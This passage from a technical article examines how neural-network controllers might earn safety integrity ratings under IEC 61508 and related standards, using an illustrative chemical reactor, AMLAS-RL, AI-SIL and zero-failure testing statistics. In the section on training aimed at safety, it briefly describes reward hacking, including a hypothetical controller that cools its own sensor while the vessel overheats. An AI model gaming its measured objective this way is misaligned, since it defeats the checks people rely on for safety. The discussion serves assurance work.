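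The examples are specific about some of the work but much vaguer about what counts as success. In the car example, the labelling policy could have two people label every image independently and a third label a random 10%. The criteria for verifying the robot's network, however, include "pixel level KPIs" and "predetermined stopping criteria" with no values for either. Neither example derives a SIL or a failure rate. They show that developers can list their methods, which is enough for class II in this scheme, but they give an assessor little help in deciding whether those methods were good enough for SIL 2.

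### Classifying the reactor's network

The usage level depends on what the company does with the network, so the same parameters can move from one level to another.

| Use of the network | Usage level | What rests on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the reactor, with an independent trip | C | The demand rate that the company claims |
| Checks the trip's sensors for drift | A2 | Any reduction in PFD that engineers credit to it |
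| Decides when the trip closes the feed valve | A1 | The trip's SIL 2 or SIL 3 |
| Controls the reactor, with no trip | A1 | SIL 3 in continuous mode |
| Writes the trip's program during design | B1 | The program, unless people check it thoroughly |
| Suggests test cases for the trip's program | B2 | The choice of tests |
| Schedules deliveries on a segregated computer | D | Nothing |

The two B levels differ in whether the AI tool allows automated decision-making in the function under development. This distinction needs some interpretation, and the table shows one natural way to apply it.

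Choosing the class takes more judgement. The camera networks in Annex B are in class II, although nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The reactor's network has perhaps a dozen inputs, and chemists understand the reaction well enough to simulate it. TR 5469 says in its introduction that it is easier to show that a model is compatible with safety requirements when the underlying science is known. So class II seems reasonable for a small network with fixed parameters, provided that its developers can show that the simulator represents the real reactor. Class II would be harder to defend for a very large network that also read operators' written notes, and such a network might belong in class III.

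Taken literally, the table rules out any use of a class III network, even at level C. Yet IEC 61508 allows a plant to run with an unrated controller if the protection is independent. The two are compatible if the company makes no safety claim for the network. A trip that fails dangerously no more than 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour keeps the reactor within its target however often the network causes a demand, as long as the trip can handle every upset the network can produce. The company then needs a SIL 3 trip. To use a SIL 2 trip, it must claim that the network causes no more than one demand every two years. Because there are no recognised development methods, it would have to support that claim with operating experience.

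### What changes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes under the name "software technology classes". Under IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to class III software.

The draft of Part 3 that IEC put out for comment is less restrictive. Its scope lists classes I, II and III without making TS 22440 a condition, though a note refers readers to that document for details. The two parts therefore conflict on whether the standard covers class III. Part 3 is meant to be used only with Part 1, so Part 1's narrower scope probably prevails. A company that cited only Part 3 to rate a class III network would have a weak case.

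A note in the draft of Part 1 does allow one use of SILs with class III. Engineers can apply the concept to the hardware that runs the software, whatever the software's class. A supplier could sell a computer suitable for SIL 3 with a class III network installed on it. The rating would mean that the computer rarely corrupts the network's calculations. If the network had learned to reduce the cooling at the wrong moment, the computer would still carry out that command. A buyer who sees "SIL 3" on the data sheet of an AI controller should ask whether it refers to the hardware or to the safety function.

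IEC has not yet published the new edition, but Part 4 of the version put to the vote defines the three classes. According to IEC's summary of Part 1, the changes to the scope include a clarification on AI, and the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. So the standard will specify which kinds of AI it covers, but developers will have to look elsewhere for how to build and check a network.

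It is less clear whether the "not recommended" entry remains. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 limits all requirements on AI to references in the scope, which seems to rule out a separate row on AI. But the list of changes in IEC's final version does not mention the row. A developer should check the architecture table in the published text before assuming the row is gone.

Two other changes to Part 3 may interest developers of learned controllers. One is a separate annex on "data driven systems". Its headings in the IEC draft concern systems with few or many configurable parameters. This suggests that the term means equipment that engineers set up by entering data, such as a signalling system that needs a track layout, rather than software that learns from data.

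The new edition also incorporates an earlier specification's rules on reusing existing software and extends them to cover SC 3 and SC 4. A company whose network has controlled similar reactors for many years might try this route. It would still have to satisfy the conditions for the network's class, and each retraining produces a new set of parameters with no service history.

### The missing document on class II

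What the standards allow for a class II network therefore depends largely on TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part will set requirements for three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The reactor with its separate trip is an example of the second. Developers are to use the document together with the functional safety standard for their field.

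BSI, the British standards body, says that TS 22440 is being written by a joint working group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. This should help TS 22440 fit with the new IEC 61508, but the two documents are at different stages. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains examples, closed only in April 2026, and the draft has further stages to pass before publication. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will require developers of class II software to follow a document that is not yet available in final form.

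Until then, nobody can give a firm maximum SIL for a class II network. The scope of the new IEC 61508 sets no maximum, but TS 22440 could introduce one, or require evidence at SIL 3 that no developer can afford to produce. In the meantime, a company can use TR 5469, although it is a technical report and imposes no requirements.

These documents may carry more weight in practice than their formal status suggests. Slides from an October 2024 International Society of Automation event (ISA, 2024) predict that certification bodies will expect developers to follow the relevant technical reports and specifications. The slides recommend applying only the relevant parts of each document. They also sketch a path by which TS 22440 could become a European standard and then a harmonised standard, which manufacturers can use to demonstrate compliance with EU law.

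### Railways, cars, machines and aircraft

Railways remain the most cautious of these sectors. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in its table of architectural techniques. The row's name avoids the ambiguity in IEC 61508 because it refers directly to machine learning, not to fault correction. *Railway Applications*, on a planned amendment, gives the row's rating as neutral at Basic Integrity, the category below SIL 1. The working group wants to acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not safety-critical, give examples, and clarify that the table is mainly about the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. These changes would make AI easier to use around the signalling system, but they would not give a neural network a route to SIL 1 or above.

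Safety standards in the car industry did not address AI at first. Analog Devices found no mention of it in ISO 26262 and concluded that in theory the guidance in IEC 61508 would apply, even though AI already seemed widespread in new cars. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog.

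ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards for systems that use AI. It defines no safety levels, so a learned component takes its ASIL from the ISO 26262 analysis. The developer must support the claimed level with an assurance argument based on the data, the design, and analysis and test results. This is more permissive than the railway table, but ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full standard. A 2026 proposal would replace it with a multi-part document.

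The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to involve an independent body in certifying safety components that use machine learning, behave in a fully or partially self-evolving way and ensure a safety function. This requirement holds even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The regulation sets no maximum SIL or performance level for these components.

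It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. The warehouse robot in TR 5469 is a good test case, because its distance network performs part of a protective stop but need not learn in service. A cautious manufacturer would involve an independent body anyway. The reactor falls mainly under other laws, such as those on pressure equipment and major accidents, so this rule may not affect it.

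Regulators and industry groups are both writing rules for machine learning in aviation. EASA, the European regulator, has divided its work into two proposals. NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI, and the second proposal applies it to particular areas of aviation. Industry experts from SAE and EUROCAE are working on a joint development standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Aircraft software normally requires line-by-line tracing. In its place, both groups are trying to define what a developer must show about the data and the training, which EASA calls learning assurance.

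In 2024 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a roadmap that separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The footnote in TR 5469 makes nearly the same distinction. A developer who wants a rating for the reactor's network should therefore plan to freeze its parameters before the assessment begins.

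## Building a case from data and training

Suppose the company freezes the network's parameters and wants the network to decide when the trip closes the feed valve. The trip needs SIL 2, so the network needs SC 2. TS 22440 may eventually explain how to earn that, but for now the company has to make its own case. (The reactor's numbers are again illustrative.)

The best argument for basing a safety rating on data and training is that conventional software earns a higher level through a stricter development process, so perhaps a network should too. Developers can write requirements for a network, control its data as strictly as programmers control code, set the pass marks before training begins and hand the finished network to a separate team.

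Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, describes how the nuclear industry makes this argument. The developer must demonstrate excellence at every stage of production, from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors must check whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Adelard expects AI to need both, but doubts that either will give as much confidence as it does for ordinary software.

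### Six stages from hazard to deployment

The best-developed version of the process argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021 for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL has six stages, and each ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. The paper's example is a simulated vehicle that must drive to a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones.

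The first stage allocates safety requirements to the learned component. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on no more than 10% of missions. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are correct and relies on the wider safety case for evidence of this. If the reactor's hazard analysis had missed the recipe that runs away at 165 °C, the developers could complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

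Next, the developers translate the requirements into design targets. For an image classifier, these might be acceptable rates of false alarms and missed objects. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the safety of one action depends on the actions that follow. Cutting the reactor's cooling for ten seconds may be harmless or may start a runaway, so the requirement has to describe whole sequences of actions. The developers also mark the requirements that conflict with the task, such as a temperature limit that reduces yield. An assessor can then see that the developers know where the network could get more reward by acting less safely, but not that they have found every dangerous sequence.

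The third stage deals with data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In reinforcement learning, most of the data comes from a simulator, so the simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the whole operating domain. The vehicle avoids this problem because it will only drive in the simulator. A reactor's developers would have to compare simulated batches with real ones, and they would have few real runaways to compare.

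This stage also produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they cannot tune the network to pass its tests.

Training is the fourth stage, and verification is the fifth. The developers record the network's design and reward function, test the candidates and pass the best one to the verification team. That team repeated the random trials and also started 250 missions close to the obstacle.

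| | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 missions) | General verification (500) | Starting near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 on any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage. The result is good evidence for the process, because an independent team found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed.

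The same results also show that a process can be completed while it remains uncertain whether the controller meets its requirements. With 1,000 missions, a score of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so even the developers' pass is doubtful. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, but the reported figure is an average of 15.9, which could include many missions that went over the limit.

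In the sixth stage, engineers install the network in the complete system, test it in realistic scenarios and log its errors. Imrie and colleagues suggest that if the vehicle still crashes, the engineers might add a shield, which replaces a dangerous command with a predefined safe one. A shield is a simple form of monitor and fallback, so even a method for assuring the learning process may involve changing the architecture when training falls short.

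Aviation has a similar scheme called learning assurance. EASA's guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning applications covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The steps of learning assurance form a W instead of the usual V. Developers set requirements, manage the data, train the model and verify it, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The second verification matters for the reactor too, because rounding the parameters to fit a small industrial computer could change the network's commands.

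In its guidance, EASA asks developers to address robustness, unintended behaviour, and the balance between a model too simple to capture the pattern and one that memorises its examples. The objectives vary with risk, much as the techniques in IEC 61508 vary with the SIL. EASA describes them as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Pai notes that the available aviation guidance does not explain how a model's performance requirements should follow from a safety target.

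### A safety level for the learned part

AMLAS does not specify how much rigour SIL 2 requires of a network. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) proposes the AI-SIL for this purpose. The method divides a function into conventional and learned parts, then assesses the complexity of each learned part's task. It bases input complexity on entropy, roughly how much the inputs can vary, and output complexity on non-determinism. Combining both with the SIL from the hazard analysis gives the AI-SIL, which sets the level of rigour for development and verification.

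If the reactor's network served as the trip's logic, it would do well on both measures. With 12 readings that can each take about 1,000 distinguishable values, its input would carry at most 120 bits, while a small greyscale camera image of 640 by 480 pixels can carry about 2.5 million bits. The network's output would either leave the valve open or close it, and nearly every state has one right answer. The AI-SIL should therefore require little beyond what SIL 2 already does.

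The network would do worse if it ran the reactor without a trip. It would start from SIL 3 and choose feed rates and cooling from a continuous range in which many settings are acceptable at any moment. As an ordinary controller behind an independent trip, it has no SIL to combine.

Retraining affects none of these results, because the inputs, the outputs and the hazard stay the same. The company could lower the AI-SIL by giving the network an easier task, such as a yes-or-no decision based on four readings, but that would change the design. The AI-SIL measures how much work a developer must do, and nobody has established what failure rate results from that work.

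Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the failure rate. Braband works for the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that AI needs a safety integrity level (SIL) whenever another control system in the same role would, because hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box. A nursing robot that gives medicine would need a SIL, but an assistance system that a person can always override normally would not.

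In their view, the assessment does change because machine learning is statistical curve fitting, and a fitted model has some probability of error. They assign part of the function's allowance for dangerous failures to the algorithm. This treats the network's errors as random, although a fixed network's errors are systematic. Adelard accepts that compromise because nobody can precisely describe the inputs on which a complex model will fail.

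Braband and Schäbe illustrate the idea with a classifier that compares one measurement with a threshold. The reactor's version could close the valve when the heating rate exceeds 2.5 °C a minute. If the rates in early runaways follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of missing one is

P(miss) = Φ((2.5 − 4.0) / 0.5) = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The trip needs a PFD of 0.005, which leaves about 0.0037 for its sensor, computer and valve.

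Tuning the threshold down to 2.3 helps by cutting the probability of a miss to about 0.0003, but it causes more false trips. That probability assumes a mean of 4.0, which is an estimate and could easily be wrong by 0.25 if it comes from four recorded runaways. If the true mean were 3.75, the original threshold would miss 0.6% of runaways, more than the whole trip's allowance, while the lower one would miss only 0.2%.

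This all depends on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre, which four runaways cannot establish. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic for a similar reason, because they assume they know the true model. For a real network, they want developers either to classify all the training data correctly or to calculate the error probability well, and they expect an assessor to spend most of the effort examining the model. A record of successful use could in theory replace that examination, but they say SIL 4 would require 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours.

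### From a safety target to a test score

Developers tend to measure a network by its accuracy on test data, while a safety analysis sets a tolerable rate of dangerous events. Pai connects the two for the network that spots no-entry signs. The system warns pilots taxiing towards a restricted area. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking for the signs themselves, so the target is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Based on an analysis of the system's possible failures, missed signs may contribute 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. A flight encounters two signs on average, so the learned component's target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

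The system has time to examine 12 images before it must raise the alert, and it confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Pai can therefore turn the target into a permitted miss rate per image, which developers can test.

The conversion can make a mediocre network look safe. Suppose the system needs detections in at least six of the 12 images, and the network misses the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵), well within the target. But the images show the same sign in the same light, over a few seconds. If the paint has faded, a fixed network may well miss the sign in all 12. In the worst case, where misses always occur together, the system overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

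More training might reduce the average miss rate without changing this pattern. Training on pictures of faded signs would be more useful, but someone has to think of including them. The reactor has the same problem, since readings taken every five seconds do not give the network 12 independent chances a minute to recognise a runaway.

Pai's method still gives developers a way to derive a model's pass mark from a hazard, which AMLAS and the AI-SIL don't provide. But its example uses an undemanding target of 10⁻³ an hour, 100 times looser than the upper limit of SIL 1.

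### What training aimed at safety can change

The company could begin by adding data. If the training set contains few early runaways, developers can simulate thousands and give them more weight. This should improve the network's response to the kinds of runaway the simulator can produce, which may be the most important improvement for the plant.

Side effects are harder to control when retraining a network than when editing a conventional program, where an engineer can correct the rule for one recipe and leave the others alone. Retraining can affect the network's response to every input, and Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effects for any but the simplest models. A correction for cold feed might introduce an error with fresh catalyst, so the company has to repeat all its tests.

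Robust training deals with small disturbances. As the network learns, an algorithm searches for slight changes to the readings that would produce the worst command, and trains the network to respond correctly to them. If the developers allow for errors of 2 °C, the network should become less likely to give a good command at 151.2 °C and a bad one at 151.3 °C. This improves the worst case and not only the average, but only within the range the developers chose, so it doesn't protect against a sensor that reads 20 °C too low. The search can also miss bad cases inside the range, unless a mathematical proof covers all of them.

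Constrained reinforcement learning spares developers from guessing how heavily to penalise danger. They measure violations separately from the reward, and the algorithm maximises the reward while keeping violations, averaged over many runs, within a limit. Suppose the reactor may spend an average of 0.1 minutes (six seconds) per batch above 170 °C. A network meets this limit if every batch spends six seconds there, but also if one batch in 1,000 spends 100 minutes there and the rest spend none. That one batch would probably be a runaway. Some variants limit the probability of a catastrophe instead, which is closer to what a safety rating requires, but developers still have to estimate that probability, usually in the simulator.

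None of these methods can correct for a hazard that the reward or cost function omits. In the vehicle example, the hazard study found that the risk to the goods becomes substantial at about 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step and 10 for a collision, so the twenty-first step carries the same penalty as the first. Unsurprisingly, the vehicle later broke a limit that its reward did not include.

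The printed reward formula in Imrie and colleagues' paper also subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The vehicle's low collision rate suggests this is only a misprint. If the code had the same error, longer training would make the vehicle collide more often.

Even a correctly written reward can favour behaviour its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse and damages its load. If a reactor's control network loses reward for high temperature readings, it might learn a flow pattern that cools the sensor while the other side of the vessel heats up. It would still get an excellent score in tests that used the same sensor.

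### Does rigour work for learning as it does for code?

A strict process improves conventional software because each phase is a chance to find and remove faults from earlier ones. For example, a reviewer can find a wrong temperature in the design before anyone programs it. Adelard doubts that this works for most machine learning, because nobody can trace how the developers' intentions become parameters, and the training data may not match the written requirements. It therefore expects following good practice to bring limited benefits for many learned components, even once the industry agrees on what good practice is.

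This criticism applies most strongly to networks that interpret images or make subjective judgements. It applies less to the reactor's network, because it has only a dozen inputs and engineers can define the danger by temperature and pressure. But Adelard also observes that if developers could identify the right behaviour for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. The reactor's engineers have already done so with a trip at 180 °C. A learned trip is attractive mainly where the rule is hard to write down, perhaps because different recipes run away in different ways, and the case from process is weakest there.

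In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They instead propose relying on the learned part as little as possible and guarding it with simpler components.

Defenders of the process argument can reply that IEC 61508 relies on a link between rigour and failure rates that nobody has proved for ordinary software either. Engineers have long criticised safety integrity levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for the most capable AI models, acknowledges these reservations and still recommends developing equivalent standards for AI. It would be a double standard to reject a network only because no one can convert its development techniques into a failure rate.

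The reply is fair, but it removes only one objection to the network. Assessors have other reasons to trust a conventional trip program. They can read it, trace a fault to a particular line and correct it, and they have decades of experience with software written this way. Learned controllers have few of these advantages so far, and the methods for developing them change so fast that written guidance can soon be out of date.

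The gap is smaller for a frozen network with few inputs and a yes-or-no output. A company with a well-checked simulator and an independent verification team could make a respectable case for such a network at SC 1, and perhaps at SC 2. At SC 3, an assessor would have to accept much more on the basis of methods that are still unproven.

### What certifiers have approved

At least one product with a learned component carries a high rating. The FL4000H, a flame detector for oil and gas plants and similar sites, uses neural networks that relate patterns of infrared radiation to fire, according to PROCESS Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry*. The diagram in MSA Safety's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024) places the network between the sensor signal processing and the outputs, so the detector's decision depends on it. The brochure lists the detector as "SIL 3 Suitable, FM Certified to IEC 61508".

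A neural network can therefore form part of a device that a certifier accepts for SIL 3. The rating covers the detector, but a SIL 3 function also needs suitable logic and a way to act on the alarm. Such ratings come with conditions. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024), which was issued to the detector's maker, General Monitors, and dates back to 2009, assumes low demand, a repair time of four hours and a test every 90 days. It applies only to the analogue output.

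These are the inputs to a hardware PFD calculation. A regular test can reveal a dead sensor or a broken output, but the detector can pass every test and still miss an unusual fire that the network fails to recognise. The certificate is therefore weak evidence that better training can raise a rating. The detector is also an easier case than a network that runs a reactor, because it has a narrow task and a certificate to EN 54-10, a separate standard for flame detectors.

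Car makers have begun to obtain certificates under ISO/PAS 8800. TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first in August, for the product development and research centre of the Chinese manufacturer Dongfeng. The certificate covers the centre's management processes, which makes it similar to the argument from rigour. An assessor has confirmed that the organisation has a suitable way to develop AI for vehicles, but Dongfeng's engineers must still make a separate safety case for each network.

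## Measuring the failure rate by testing

An assessor who approves the way a team builds networks still does not know how often any one network fails. The developers can try to measure this by running the finished network many times and counting its failures. An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 allows for such evidence, with guidelines for judging existing software by its operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors have told Ladkin of many developers who want to conclude from a simple calculation on their logged hours that their software qualifies for SIL 2, 3 or 4. The calculation is valid only under conditions that such logs generally do not meet.

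### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a network fails on each demand with probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. The chance that it handles n demands in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester chooses n so that a network exactly at p would pass only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

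For a controller that works continuously, testers count hours instead of demands. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of running T hours without one is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester needs about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/λ hours.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a test with no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

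The table gives Ladkin and Littlewood's figures for 95% confidence, with the hours also converted to years.

| SIL | Demands without failure (low demand) | Hours without failure (high or continuous demand) | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Each row uses the highest failure rate allowed in the SIL's band, so a test of this length with no failures only just places a function in that band. Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 × 10⁶ hours at SIL 1, ten times the table's figure, which would be enough to demonstrate the lowest rate in that band. Their figure for SIL 4 matches the table.

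A low-demand claim is therefore testable, at least in principle. A team with a good simulator might run 300 demands in a day, and even 30,000 is manageable. A continuous claim soon becomes impractical to test, since one controller would need to run for 34 years for SIL 1 and 3,400 years for SIL 3. Low-demand tests are shorter because they can skip idle time. If a trip has to act once in ten years, a test can cover just the few minutes when it has to act. A controller in continuous mode can fail in any hour, so its test can't skip any.

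The reactor's network (with illustrative numbers, as before) could face any of three tests, depending on its job.

| Job of the network | Claim | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decides when the trip closes the valve | Half of the trip's PFD of 0.005 | 1,200 demands |
| Controls the reactor, with an independent trip | At most 0.1 demands a year | 30 plant-years |
| Controls the reactor, with no trip | At most 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures a year | 6,000 plant-years |

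A company with ten identical reactors could collect 30 plant-years in three years. But to have a good chance of passing, the network's true demand rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate. If the network causes 0.1 demands a year, the company should expect three demands in 30 plant-years, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. At 0.05 demands a year the chance is 22%, and at 0.01 it is 74%. Better training makes the network more likely to pass, but it does not shorten the test.

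### When the test finds a failure

If the network causes one demand during the test, the company can still reach 95% confidence by extending the test from 30 plant-years to about 47. If it causes two, the test needs to run for about 63.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case. A utility company offered to show, separately from the licensing process, that the software protecting a nuclear reactor had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 10⁻³. The company planned to run 5,000 realistic demands on a simulator. For 99% confidence, 4,603 demands without failure would be enough, or 6,636 with one failure. The target was modest enough to test because the reactor had other protection, including a simple secondary system without software.

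When testing reveals a fault in safety-critical software, engineers fix it, and the regulator counts only the failure-free demands since the fix. Littlewood and Wright show that requiring the same 4,600 demands again can be too lenient, because it ignores the earlier failure. Their method requires 5,635 further failure-free demands if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 if it came on the last demand of the planned test.

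Developers of learned controllers could easily exploit the lenient version without meaning to. Suppose they retrain the network after every failed test and start a new test, but the retraining does not improve it. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each 95% test, so over 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

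Even the stricter method assumes that a repair does not introduce a new fault. This is a considerable assumption for ordinary software, and a larger one for a network, because retraining may change its every response. Any company that plans to keep retraining faces the problem of deciding how much of the old record still counts for a new version.

### The limits described in 1993

Extrapolating from earlier repairs may not spare developers a long test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to fit a line to a program's failure rate after each repair. The program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their target, like those for aircraft systems, was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission.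 The line reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Measuring the failure rate without extrapolation is also impractical. A system that meets this target fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why repairs bring diminishing returns. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of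 the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A developer who plots a network's test failures against rounds of retraining makes the same kind of extrapolation. This one has less support, because retraining can remove common errors while adding rare, dangerous ones.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how much confidence a failure-free record justifies when there is no other evidence. After a system has run for a time t without failure, the chance that it will run for another t without failure is one half. Someone who wants even odds that a system will run for 10⁹ hours without failure must therefore first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours. Anyone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and then claims even odds that it will run for a million without failure must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

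Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and argue that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence that people can collect about it and how much testing they can do. They reject the reading, common among later writers, that the paper set a fixed limit such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Their view seems right, and it explains why the reactor's three tests give such different results. The 1993 arguments rule out testing as the main evidence for a network that runs the reactor without a trip, but not for one that only has to recognise 1,200 runaways.

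### The conditions for a valid test

The 3/p rule holds if the software stays the same throughout the test, the trials are independent, the inputs are realistic and the testers notice every failure. A conventional trip can nearly meet all four conditions. For a learned controller, some of them are harder to meet than others.

Keeping the software the same is the easiest condition to meet, because developers can freeze the parameters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires this for using test results in a reliability claim. The difficulty is mostly commercial, because the company has to leave one version in service for years while its developers have newer versions that they believe are better.

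Whether the trials are independent depends on the network's job. For a trip, each demand can be a separate trial if the software starts from the same state every time. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a function, much like the reactor's trip, that stores recent temperatures and acts if they rise too fast. Its demands still count as separate trials despite this memory, as long as nothing carries over from one demand to the next. If a network runs the reactor continuously, its commands are not independent trials, because readings five seconds apart are closely related and a poor command now can cause trouble an hour later. A million commands therefore amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, and the company should count whole batches or plant-years instead.

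Even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can matter. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who begins 75% confident that a system's PFD is no worse than 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim SIL 4. If the assessor also allows some chance that the results depend on one another, demands handled without failure raise the confidence at first but eventually lower it, because a very long run without failures suggests that the test cases are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. If the assessor also accepts that the system might have no faults, the confidence levels off. Salako and Zhao consider that possible for a simple nuclear protection system, but not for the learned software in a self-driving car.

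Realistic inputs are probably the hardest condition for a learned controller to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs must have the same distribution in the test as in service, not just a similar one. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs in the operating record but sometimes occurs in a new application, the software will fail there. Engineers can look for such a mode in the code of a conventional program, but a network could have many small regions of inputs that produce bad commands, and nobody has a list of them.

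Keeping separate records for different situations helps. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure probability rarely suits a learned component, because its performance depends so much on context. For example, a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain. They divide the operating domain into situations and update the failure estimate for each as data come in. When they tried this on an object detector for road scenes, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

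Dividing the demands by situation leaves less evidence for each one. If the reactor's 1,200 clean demands fall equally into eight situations, each has 150, and the lowest failure probability the company can claim for each is 0.02. The overall figure of 0.0025 holds as long as the mix of situations stays the same. If a new supplier makes cold feed common, the company can claim only 0.02 for demands with cold feed.

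When the claim is about the demand rate, every failure is easy to notice because the trip's log records each demand. It is harder when the network decides whether to trip. If it closes the valve and nothing happens, the reactor may have been about to run away, or the network may have been wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with a monitor that can make a car brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use.

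Salako and Muhammad also find that records which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Suppose there are two wrong decisions in the reactor's log of 1,200 real demands. The claim of 0.0025 holds if both were unnecessary trips, but if both were missed runaways, the record supports only about 0.005, which is the allowance for the whole trip.

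### Simulation and rare-event sampling

At one demand every ten years, 1,200 real demands would take 12,000 years, so the company has to simulate them. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can verify even extreme targets if a system rarely receives an input and each test is quick. They calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, verifying their 10⁻⁹ target would take 1.1 million years for a system with ten inputs a second but 16 days for one with a single input a month. They set such slow systems aside because their subject was real-time control, and they warn that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

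Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle, even for continuous operation. If a simulator runs the reactor 1,000 times faster than real time, 1,000 computers can cover 6,000 plant-years in about two days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that fast simulation shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy.

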